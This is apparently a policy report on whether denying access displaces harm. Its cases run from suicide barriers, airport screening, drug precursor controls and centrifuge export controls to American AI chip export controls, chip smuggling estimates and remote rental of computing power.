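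| Other sites of a different or unspecified type | +19% | −10% to +58% |
| Same method, all locations | −23% | −35% to −8% |
| Other methods | +4% | −10% to +22% |
| All suicides | −3% | −17% to +14% |

The fall in suicides by the same method across all locations is the best evidence that most people did not go to another site. The last row is much less informative. In Australia, frequently used sites account for about 1 per cent of all suicides, so even if barriers saved everyone who would have died at these sites, the effect would be too small to detect in a total with a margin of error of about 15 per cent.

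Auckland took down the barrier on one bridge and later built a better one, which created a natural experiment. Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013) report in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* that deaths there rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a year after the removal and stopped with the new barrier. But the number of suicides by the same method across Auckland did not change. Everyone may have gone elsewhere, or two or three deaths a year may have been too few to noticeably affect the city's figures.

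The Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco had far more deaths. Workers finished installing safety nets there in January 2024. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025), in *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers*, found that suicides fell by 73 per cent, from 2.48 a month before the work began to 0.67 a month in 2024. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in* reports eight deaths in 2024 and four in 2025, with none in the last six months of 2025.

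The Golden Gate results are already influencing policy. *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Democratic and a Republican US senator have proposed helping state and local governments build similar barriers. But Shin and colleagues could not test for displacement because they had no data on deaths elsewhere, so the case for the bill depends on what happened at other sites.

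There are also fewer of those sites than the number of reviews suggests. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systematic reviews. Ten included barriers of this kind, but together they drew on only 22 studies. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or explained why they left out particular studies.

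Barriers therefore probably save lives, but the share of suicides displaced is uncertain. Economists who model the value of barriers have assumed anything from no substitution to complete substitution.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

In the early 1970s most of the world's major airports began to screen passengers and baggage. Clarke records that hijackings fell from about 70 a year to about 15. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist William Landes studied American hijackings between 1961 and 1976 and found far fewer after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Screening may not explain the whole fall, since the United States and Cuba also agreed that year to punish or return hijackers. Still, CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime programmes, rates airport screening as "Promising"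 for reducing hijackings.

In 1997 Clarke accepted that terrorists might have turned to other attacks without researchers noticing. Two economists, Enders and Sandler, had already looked for such shifts in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), which combined two statistical methods to analyze quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988.

The first, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type. It can detect, for example, whether kidnappings tend to rise after hijackings fall. The second, intervention analysis, adds a variable for a change in policy. A simplified equation for kidnappings would be:

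Kidnappings this quarter = *a* + *b* × past kidnappings + *c* × past hijackings + *d* × detectors + chance

"Detectors" is 0 before screening began and 1 afterwards, so *d* is the immediate change in kidnappings once screening starts, after allowing for earlier attacks. Each other type of attack has its own equation. The long-run effect can differ from *d* because a fall in hijackings in one quarter also changes the number of kidnappings the model predicts for the next.

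Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Fortifying embassies also reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. President Reagan's "get tough" policy, which included two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable lasting effect on attacks against American interests.

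Some of this displacement may have been malign. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of facilities may have led to fewer incidents but more harm to people.

However, only about 20 of the study's 84 quarters came before the detectors. Anything else that permanently changed terrorism around 1973 could look like an effect of screening. Also, if one group gave up hijacking while an unrelated group took up kidnapping, the totals would look just like displacement.

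Henda Hsu and Robert Apel dealt with the last problem in 2015 by studying only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. They compared these groups' attacks before and after, and found a mixture of displacement and diffusion of benefits that varied with the type of attack, the target and the weapon. So even groups willing to attack aviation did not simply replace each blocked hijacking with another attack.

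Whether hijackers switched methods probably depended on what they wanted. Many of the Americans who hijacked aircraft before 1973 acted alone and wanted to go to Cuba, and assassinating an ambassador would not have served that purpose. A group that wanted publicity or the release of prisoners had more alternatives to hijacking.

Some attackers switch methods within minutes. *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016) describes an attack on Istanbul's main airport. Turkish officials said that security staff turned the attackers away at the screening point by the terminal entrance, and that the attackers then came back with long-range weapons.

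### Passing impulses and lasting goals

Suicidal people switch methods less than terrorist groups do, and how long the motive lasts explains this better than how strong it is. Both may be willing to give up everything for what they want. A barrier doesn't have to stop a suicidal person forever if the crisis passes before they find another method, but a group that wants to overthrow a government will usually still want to next year.

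Suppose that half of the people who still have a motive lose it every *h* days, and that they need *d* days to find and prepare a substitute route. The share who still have the motive when the route is ready is ½ raised to the power *d*/*h*. If the motive halves every day and the substitute takes three days, one in eight people still have it. If it halves every five years and the substitute takes six months, 93 per cent do. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the same obstacle can stop most people in a crisis and hardly any committed organisations.

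Organisations have more money and knowledge than individuals, and they can replace members who lose heart. They also tend to accept several methods, whereas many suicidal people seem to accept only one or a few. According to the University of Alabama, Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses that economise on scarce resources. When one type of attack requires more resources, he expects them to use more of a similar type. But a group may also carry out fewer attacks overall, because the choice-structuring properties of attacks limit what it will accept as a substitute.

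Some people are suicidal for years, and some terrorists act on a brief burst of anger, so the type of act doesn't reliably show how long the motive will last. When assessing a new measure, it is more useful to ask how long the people it blocks will keep wanting the outcome and how many other methods they would accept. If there are many long-lasting groups, the defender also has to worry that any one of them will succeed.

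### Protecting more than one target

If attackers can choose between targets, protecting the most valuable one may only send them to the next. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses this as a game in which the defender first divides a limited budget between several sites. The attacker then chooses the site with the highest expected payoff, which is the damage a successful attack would do multiplied by its chance of success.

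Suppose a successful attack would do 100 units of damage at target A and 60 at target B. An attack on an undefended target always succeeds, and each unit of defence lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. The defender has 16 units of defence to allocate.

| Defence at A and B | Expected loss at A | Expected loss at B | The group attacks | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
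| 16 and 0 | 20 | 60 | B | 60 |
| 8 and 8 | 60 | 36 | A | 60 |
| 11 and 5 | 45 | 45 | Either | 45 |

Putting all the defence into A makes it very safe but leaves B as an easy alternative. An equal split does no better, because A is worth more and is still the best target. The best plan makes the expected losses from attacks on A and B equal, because as long as one target is more attractive, the defender can reduce the loss by moving some defence to it.

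Sites of little value can reasonably go without any defence. With a budget of eight units, the defender should spend all of them on A, because no attacker would choose B until the expected loss at A falls to 60.

The 11–5 split would be wrong for a danger that doesn't choose its target. If a natural disaster were equally likely to strike A or B and defences worked in the same way, the average loss would be 45 with this split but only 40 with everything spent on A. Powell therefore treats threats with both a deliberate and a natural source, such as disease, as a separate problem. Zhuang and Bier (2007), who built a similar model, criticise "all-hazards" planning, which is meant to protect against every kind of emergency, because it doesn't explicitly account for how terrorists will respond.

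Powell also considers defences that protect every site at once, such as intelligence and border control, which an attacker can't avoid by choosing another site. Suppose the defender spends four of the 16 units on intelligence that stops a fifth of all plots. The best use of the other 12 is 9.5 at A and 2.5 at B, which makes the expected loss 52.5 at each. Intelligence then reduces that to 42, which is better than the 45 from guarding the sites alone. If intelligence stopped only a tenth of plots, the loss would be about 47, and the defender would do better to spend all 16 units on guards.

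In practice, the defender may not know which target the attackers prefer. They might care more about B because it is famous, for example. The 11–5 split still limits the defender's expected loss to 45, whichever target they choose. But if the defender knew the attackers would choose B regardless, putting all 16 units there would reduce the expected loss to 12. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* describes a related model in which the defender weighs the attackers' possible preferences and minimises the expected total loss.

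The example also assumes that the group will attack something. If it would attack only for an expected payoff of at least 50, the 11–5 split would deter it, while spending everything on A would still lead to an attack on B. Evening out the expected losses can therefore prevent an attack as well as reduce the damage.

Two separate owners might not reach that result. If A's owner cares only about A, every unit of spending that pushes A's expected loss below B's seems worthwhile, even though the attack has only moved to B. Owners of cars with visible trackers have the same incentive.

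## What happened when drug ingredients and nuclear technology were controlled?

Terrorists who find one target protected can attack another, but a drug producer who can no longer buy an ingredient has to find a new supplier, recipe or place to work. Governments have tried for decades to deny materials to drug producers, and also to other governments that might want nuclear weapons. These efforts are the closest historical tests of keeping materials from organised buyers with money and technical skill. Denial often had a large effect at first, but buyers usually found another route within a few months or years.

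Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) point out in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that a drug control can fail in two ways. Producers may replace the missing supply, as methamphetamine producers did, or users may switch to another drug, as many users of the painkiller OxyContin did.

### Methamphetamine ingredients

In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that seem to have supplied more than half the ingredients for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by 50 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

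The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity and hospital admissions took about 18 months to return nearly to their old levels. If admissions halved at once and then rose steadily, the operation prevented about as many as would normally occur in four and a half months. That is a good result for closing two companies, but the DEA could not repeat it by closing the same companies again.

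According to research that Alpert and colleagues cite, other controls on particular ingredients also raised prices only briefly, because producers switched to ingredients the rules did not cover.

Controls seem to have affected small producers more than large ones. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a state law that required a prescription for medicines containing a methamphetamine ingredient. The number of small laboratories fell, but the drug's price did not change, and production may have moved out of the state. Small producers used to dominate the Czech market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports that organised criminals and foreign nationals became more involved after the government regulated the ingredients, and that non-fatal poisonings did not clearly fall. Fewer home laboratories probably mean fewer fires and less toxic waste,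 but users in both places could still buy the drug.

Shortages of other drugs have also been temporary. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* lists shortages of heroin in Australia in 2000 and in Western Europe in 2010, and of cocaine after American ingredient controls in 1989 and 2006. Nobody is sure why these shortages happened when most enforcement has no such effect.

### OxyContin and heroin

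OxyContin releases the opioid oxycodone slowly, over about 12 hours, so each pill contains a lot of it. People who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, gave no public notice when it stopped shipping the old pill in August 2010. Four days later it began shipping a version that turned gummy when crushed.

Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent over the next four years. Heroin deaths, which had changed little in the previous decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

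*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) used the timing to test whether the new pill caused the rise. A statistical search for the month in which the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed identified September 2010. Supplies of seven other opioids showed no downward break in trend around that time, so a general crackdown on painkillers does not explain the change. Heroin deaths rose most in states where people had used a lot of oxycodone and heroin was already easy to find.

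Alpert and colleagues compared states with high and low rates of OxyContin misuse. Before 2010, the two groups had almost the same level and trend of heroin deaths. Afterwards, each percentage point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or about one extra heroin death a year for every 320 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulated OxyContin pill may explain as much as 80 per cent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

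Both studies found no fall in total deaths. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented.

Some researchers object that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agree that deaths had risen slightly from 2007, but a slow rise does not explain the sharp change in 2010. A better objection is that both studies cover only the first few years. A pill that is hard to crush might also stop some people from ever becoming addicted, but that benefit would take longer to appear.

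In a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3 per cent had stopped using drugs altogether. The rest presumably kept taking OxyContin in some form, so about 11 in 12 of those who gave it up moved to another drug. The true share was probably lower, because a survey of people in treatment misses anyone who quit without help. But if heroin kills more of its users than the pills did, even a much lower share could cancel the whole benefit.

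The displacement was neither benign nor malign in terms of deaths alone, but it looks malign when other harms are included, because former pill users now depended on an illegal drug of unknown strength. Alpert and colleagues also found some evidence that deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, rose more in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest.

Purdue's change had nearly complete coverage and came without warning, as the experience with car locks suggests such changes should. It still failed to reduce deaths because users had an acceptable substitute that Purdue did not control.

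### Did an ingredient shortage reduce fentanyl deaths?

Fentanyl later replaced heroin in much of the American market. Overdose deaths from all drugs peaked at about 112,400 in the year to August 2023 and fell to about 66,900 in the year to April 2026 (Dasgupta 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). Researchers disagree about whether access denial caused much of the decline.

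In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue that a major fentanyl shortage began in 2023. The purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 per cent to 11 per cent by the end of 2024, police reported fewer seizures, and Reddit users complained of shortages more often. Overdose deaths also fell in Canada, which American policies cannot easily explain.

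Vangelov and colleagues suggest more tentatively that Chinese action against sellers of fentanyl ingredients caused the shortage. An earlier Chinese control had displaced the trade. Dasgupta says China's 2018 ban on fentanyl production gave Mexican groups the chance to make the drug themselves, but they still needed ingredients from abroad. In 2025 the DEA reported that many Mexican producers were having trouble getting some of the main ingredients.

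The timing fits the Chinese explanation poorly. A former US official, writing for Carnegie India (2026), credits American diplomacy that culminated in a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that deaths began to fall months before that meeting, and critics doubt that China had done anything effective by then. A shortage could still have had some other cause.

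In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested the shortage theory region by region. If purity drives deaths, deaths should rise and fall with purity.

| Region | Change in fentanyl death rate while recorded purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change while it halved (October 2023 to September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
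| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Overdose deaths rose with drug purity only in the West. They were also more strongly correlated with inflation and consumer confidence than with purity, which shows how easily unrelated trends could match after the pandemic.

This is a good reason to distrust the purity figures, but weaker evidence against a shortage. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA temporarily told its laboratories to concentrate on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer. Purity on the street may therefore not have doubled as recorded, in which case deaths would not be expected to rise. There were also only 15 monthly figures for the first period and 12 for the second. In the second period, deaths fell by nearly the same percentage in all four regions, which suggests a common cause, though not necessarily a shortage.

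Urine tests don't depend on which seizures the DEA chose to analyse. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* (2026) reports falling concentrations among people entering treatment in Chicago. The fall could reflect a weaker supply or people choosing to take less.

Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, considered several other explanations. (Reuter also worked on the original shortage study.)

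- Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription in 2023. But the share of ambulance cases in which somebody had given it before the crew arrived rose only from about 16 to 20 per cent.
- The government made it easier to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction. More doctors prescribed it, but the number of patients hardly changed.
- Dealers increasingly mixed fentanyl with xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that causes severe wounds. In one set of interviews, 46 of 52 people said they had responded by using less, taking the drug differently or abstaining.
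- So many users had died that fewer people remained at risk. Fentanyl killed about 403,000 people between 2015 and 2023, but nobody has a reliable count of how many used it.

*Why have overdose deaths decreased?* (2025) adds that fewer people were starting on opioids. The number of opioid prescriptions dispensed per 100 people fell from 46.8 in 2019 to 37.5 in 2023. This probably helped, but such a gradual decline does not easily explain why deaths halved in two years.

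Midgette and Reuter report that overdose deaths not involving fentanyl have stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018, so whatever changed was specific to fentanyl. Dasgupta and colleagues say that deaths involving stimulants also fell, which would suggest a wider cause. The two claims may be compatible, because many people who die after taking stimulants have also taken fentanyl. If Midgette and Reuter's figures are right, they also suggest that few people died from a substitute drug, unlike after the OxyContin change.

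A shortage probably contributed to the fall in deaths, but nobody can yet say how much. Even if it caused only a quarter of the fall since 2023, it would have prevented over 11,000 deaths a year.

The supply may already be recovering in the West. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) reports that fentanyl concentrations in patients' urine there fell by 59 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024. They then rose by 268 per cent in two years, to about 50 per cent above their early 2023 level. Over the same years, the western market shifted from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. Concentrations in the other three regions were still 34 to 65 per cent below their early 2023 levels. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026)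 reports that overdose deaths fell by 12 per cent nationally in the year to March 2026 but rose in 430 counties.

### Predicting where drug traffic will go

Police target drug shipments more often than ingredients. The drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers "can usually just replace" a large shipment that police seize. They can also send the next one by another route.

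In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, Dell (2014) tried to predict which roads traffickers would use after a crackdown. In the first version of her model, traffickers take the shortest route through Mexico's road network from the place of production to the American border. A crackdown closes a town to them, so they take the shortest route that avoids it.

Suppose a producing town has three routes to the border. The first passes through towns A and B and costs 7 units. The second passes through A and C and costs 9. The third passes through D and costs 11.

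| Crackdown in | Cheapest open route | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Through A and B | 7 |
| B | Through A and C | 9 |
| A | Through D | 11 |
| B and C | Through D | 11 |
| A and D | None | – |

A crackdown in A achieves as much as crackdowns in both B and C, because the two cheaper routes pass through A. It makes the trade unprofitable if a load earns 10 units, but if a load earns 50, the traffickers lose a little money and carry on.

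To test the model, Dell needed crackdowns that weren't just a response to drug traffic, so she used close mayoral elections in 2007 and 2008. The conservative National Action Party (PAN) was leading the national fight against traffickers, and PAN mayors tended to bring crackdowns. When a few votes decide an election, the winner is close to random, so towns where the PAN narrowly won should otherwise resemble towns where it narrowly lost.

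When the model predicted that a route would shift into a municipality, the value of drugs seized there rose by about 18 per cent. Seizures of cocaine, which usually travelled by different routes, did not rise, which makes greater police effort a less likely explanation. Simply predicting that traffic would move to neighbouring municipalities did not work. Studies that look for displacement only in a buffer area can therefore miss it, because the next-best route may be far away.

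A second version of the model adds congestion, because a border crossing becomes riskier as more traffickers use it. If the three routes in the example end at different crossings, and each of 20 loads adds 0.2 to the cost of its crossing, traffickers send 15 loads through B and 5 through C. Both routes then cost 10, so nobody gains by switching. After a crackdown in B, the traffic moves to two other towns, with 15 loads going through C and 5 through D, and the cost of every load rises to 12. Dell estimates that congestion costs traffickers nearly as much as distance does, and that almost all of the congestion cost arises at the crossings into the United States.

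Dell could not estimate what share of trafficking was displaced, because nobody knows how much of each drug travelled by each route beforehand. She thinks the crackdowns probably did not greatly reduce the drug supply for long, but they increased violence. Municipalities where the PAN narrowly won had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 people each year than those where it narrowly lost. Most of the dead were traffickers, apparently because rivals tried to take territory from groups that the crackdown had weakened. Killings also rose along the new routes, but Dell roughly estimates that the effect in the crackdown towns was about 30 times larger.

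### Centrifuges built at home

Governments that want nuclear weapons are the most capable buyers. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), the hardest step in making a weapon is producing the special uranium or plutonium it requires. Gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to separate one form of uranium from another, have become the most common way to do this. Exporting countries therefore restrict sales of centrifuges and the equipment for making them.

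In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that these restrictions no longer keep the technology from most countries. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and most countries' industrial ability has grown greatly since. Kemp studied the history of centrifuge programmes in about 20 countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that in 14 of them, small teams succeeded with resources that many developing countries could now match. Kemp concludes that access to technology stopped being the main obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s, and that today's controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied.

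A home-built centrifuge can serve as a substitute even if it performs poorly. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that the best commercial machines became roughly a hundred times more productive than the early models. A company selling reactor fuel could not compete using the early models, but a government that wants a few weapons does not have to compete on price, so it may accept a much larger and less efficient plant.

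Supporters of controls can reply that governments would have had little reason to risk buying centrifuge designs and parts abroad if centrifuges had been easy to build at home. The technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Buying abroad also exposed these governments to detection. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later without ever having a working enrichment plant. Iran began buying designs and parts in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Controls, technical trouble and politics all contributed to that delay.

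Kemp's history is good evidence that controls cannot stop a capable government that is willing to use a basic design. It is weaker evidence that controls achieve nothing, because a government may take longer without foreign help, and the delay may give others time to act. The evidence that controls expose programmes is also one-sided, because investigators discover secret programmes partly by following imports and are less likely to find one that imports nothing. Tighter controls might encourage governments to build at home, where their programmes are harder to detect.

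If nearly any country could build centrifuges, then most countries without nuclear weapons lack them because they have not tried to get them. Kemp therefore wants governments to do more to address why countries seek weapons. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that American experts have argued about this since 1945 and doubts that one article will settle it.

### When denial lasts

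| What governments or companies restricted | Substitute | Time to recover or switch | Did total harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Other ingredients and suppliers | 4 to 18 months | Yes, temporarily |
| Crushable OxyContin | Heroin | About a month | No |
| Fentanyl ingredients, perhaps from 2023 | Stronger powder in the West | About two years, in the West only | Yes, but the cause is uncertain |
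| Mexican trafficking routes | The next cheapest route | Not measured | Probably not, and killings rose |
| Centrifuge technology | Home-built or smuggled machines | Often many years | Unknown |

Authorities can cut off access to a product when it has few suppliers. The DEA could disrupt a national market by closing two companies, but no police force could close every road in Mexico. The effect does not necessarily last, though. OxyContin had only one supplier, and its users switched to heroin almost at once because heroin dealers were already in business.

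A chokepoint achieves less when methamphetamine cooks or governments can make their own supply, which only has to be good enough for the buyer's purpose. Controls work best against people who cannot make even a poor version, so they tend to remove small producers and leave organised ones.

High profits help drug producers survive a shortage of ingredients. If an ingredient makes up 2 per cent of a drug's selling price and a control makes it ten times as expensive, the producer's costs rise by only 18 per cent of the selling price, and the producer may pass some of that on to customers. Governments that want nuclear weapons for their security may tolerate far greater increases in cost.

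How much of the time a drug is scarce depends on how quickly producers and regulators respond to each other. If producers need four months to replace a banned ingredient and regulators need 12 months to ban the replacement, the drug is scarce for a quarter of the time. If producers need 18 months and regulators still need 12, it is scarce for 60 per cent of the time. Regulators can therefore prolong scarcity by acting faster as well as by making substitutes harder to find, and the same would apply to export controls on AI chips. But this works only while buyers still need something that regulators can restrict, and a country that can already build a basic centrifuge from ordinary materials does not.

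## Where do those denied AI computing power turn?

Drug producers who lose an ingredient can often change the recipe, but nobody knows how to train a leading AI model without many specialised chips. Governments that want to hold back a rival's AI have therefore concentrated on denying the rival "compute", the computing power these chips supply.

Chips look like a good chokepoint because officials can count them and few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Data and training methods are much easier to copy. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the largest data centres use too much power and land to escape detection by satellites and grid monitoring.

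Chips are a worse chokepoint than drug ingredients in one respect. A methamphetamine producer uses up each delivery of ingredients and has to buy more, but a chip that gets past the controls works for years.

### American controls since 2022

The United States first restricted chip-making machines and sales to particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the controls to advanced chips, and it tightened them a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within the limits. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when the department began requiring a licence for it. The department lifted that restriction in July, but China's government then restricted imports of the chip.

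In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. On 19 November a new rule took effect, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Chip exporters now need a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

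Congress may soon tighten chip export controls further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this, and Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The government still allows some sales of the H200, which is one generation older. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. The MATCH Act would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Beijing objected to the plan in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat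 to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

Chinese buyers have never faced a complete ban. The limits have changed several times in four years, and buyers usually had some legal way to get computing power.

### Smuggling

Smugglers may have supplied about a third of the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that they supplied 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

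Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, one based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and the other on chips resold to buyers in China. The two should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

The researchers drew 12 cases of chip diversion from indictments and press investigations. The smallest involved a student with six chips. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth. Another large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian data centres seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. The 12 cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that.

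The researchers then reduced the total, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Their middle guess was that 25 per cent of smuggling had been discovered, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They expected a higher rate than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier deals.

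A rough calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose that half of the alleged 282,000 reached China.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 176,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 10% | 1,410,000 |

Epoch AI's diversion estimate is about 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about detection could account for nearly all of that range.

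The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so journalists could find sellers and talk to them. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 in 2024. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips passed through such sellers. With middling values of 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, the sellers would handle 117,000 chips, and the total number of smuggled chips would be about 143,000. Over both years, the method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

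The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely heavily on journalists' reporting and share five cases. Their intervals are also so wide that they would overlap even if one estimate were three times too high. An earlier estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100-equivalents, is also close. But ChinaTalk started from work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about sellers from the same work.

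*Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a further investigation into how Chinese firms get around the export rules. *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the scale of the smuggling was still unknown after Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress.

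The main proposed countermeasure is to check where chips are. In one method, a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The American chip industry's trade body called such requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, that the company could track its chips.

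Under the act, however, the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of this method, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare, just as drivers in Rajasthan learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The department would also have up to a year to impose any requirement. Many chips already in use cannot support location checks, so for several years the measure would cover only some chips, as Britain's steering locks covered only some cars.

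### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies did not need to smuggle chips because they could legally rent them in another country. Renting was legal because BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that export controls do not apply to computing power supplied over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Chinese developers could therefore use more computing power than China contained, and Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips.

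The new rule applies when a data centre provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or roughly a thousandth of what xAI had at the end of 2025. BIS counts linked data centres as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

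It is too early to know what the renters will do. Some may move to data centres in countries not on BIS's list of five, although BIS can add countries and has threatened penalties for those that tolerate evasion. Others may buy smuggled or Chinese chips. That would have a drawback for the United States, because a data centre can cut off a customer who rents chips, but nobody outside China can easily switch off a chip already there.

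Some American lawmakers want to monitor customers who rent computing power as well as license them. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A voluntary system would do little about a company like Megaspeed, if the suspicions about it are correct.

### Chinese chips

Chinese companies can also use chips made in China. Rahman's assumed prices and Epoch AI's figures on smuggled chips and the H20 allow a rough cost comparison.

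| Chip | Price for the computing power of one H100 |
|---|---|
| H100 at the normal price | $25,000 |
| Smuggled H100 | $37,500 to $50,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $43,000 |
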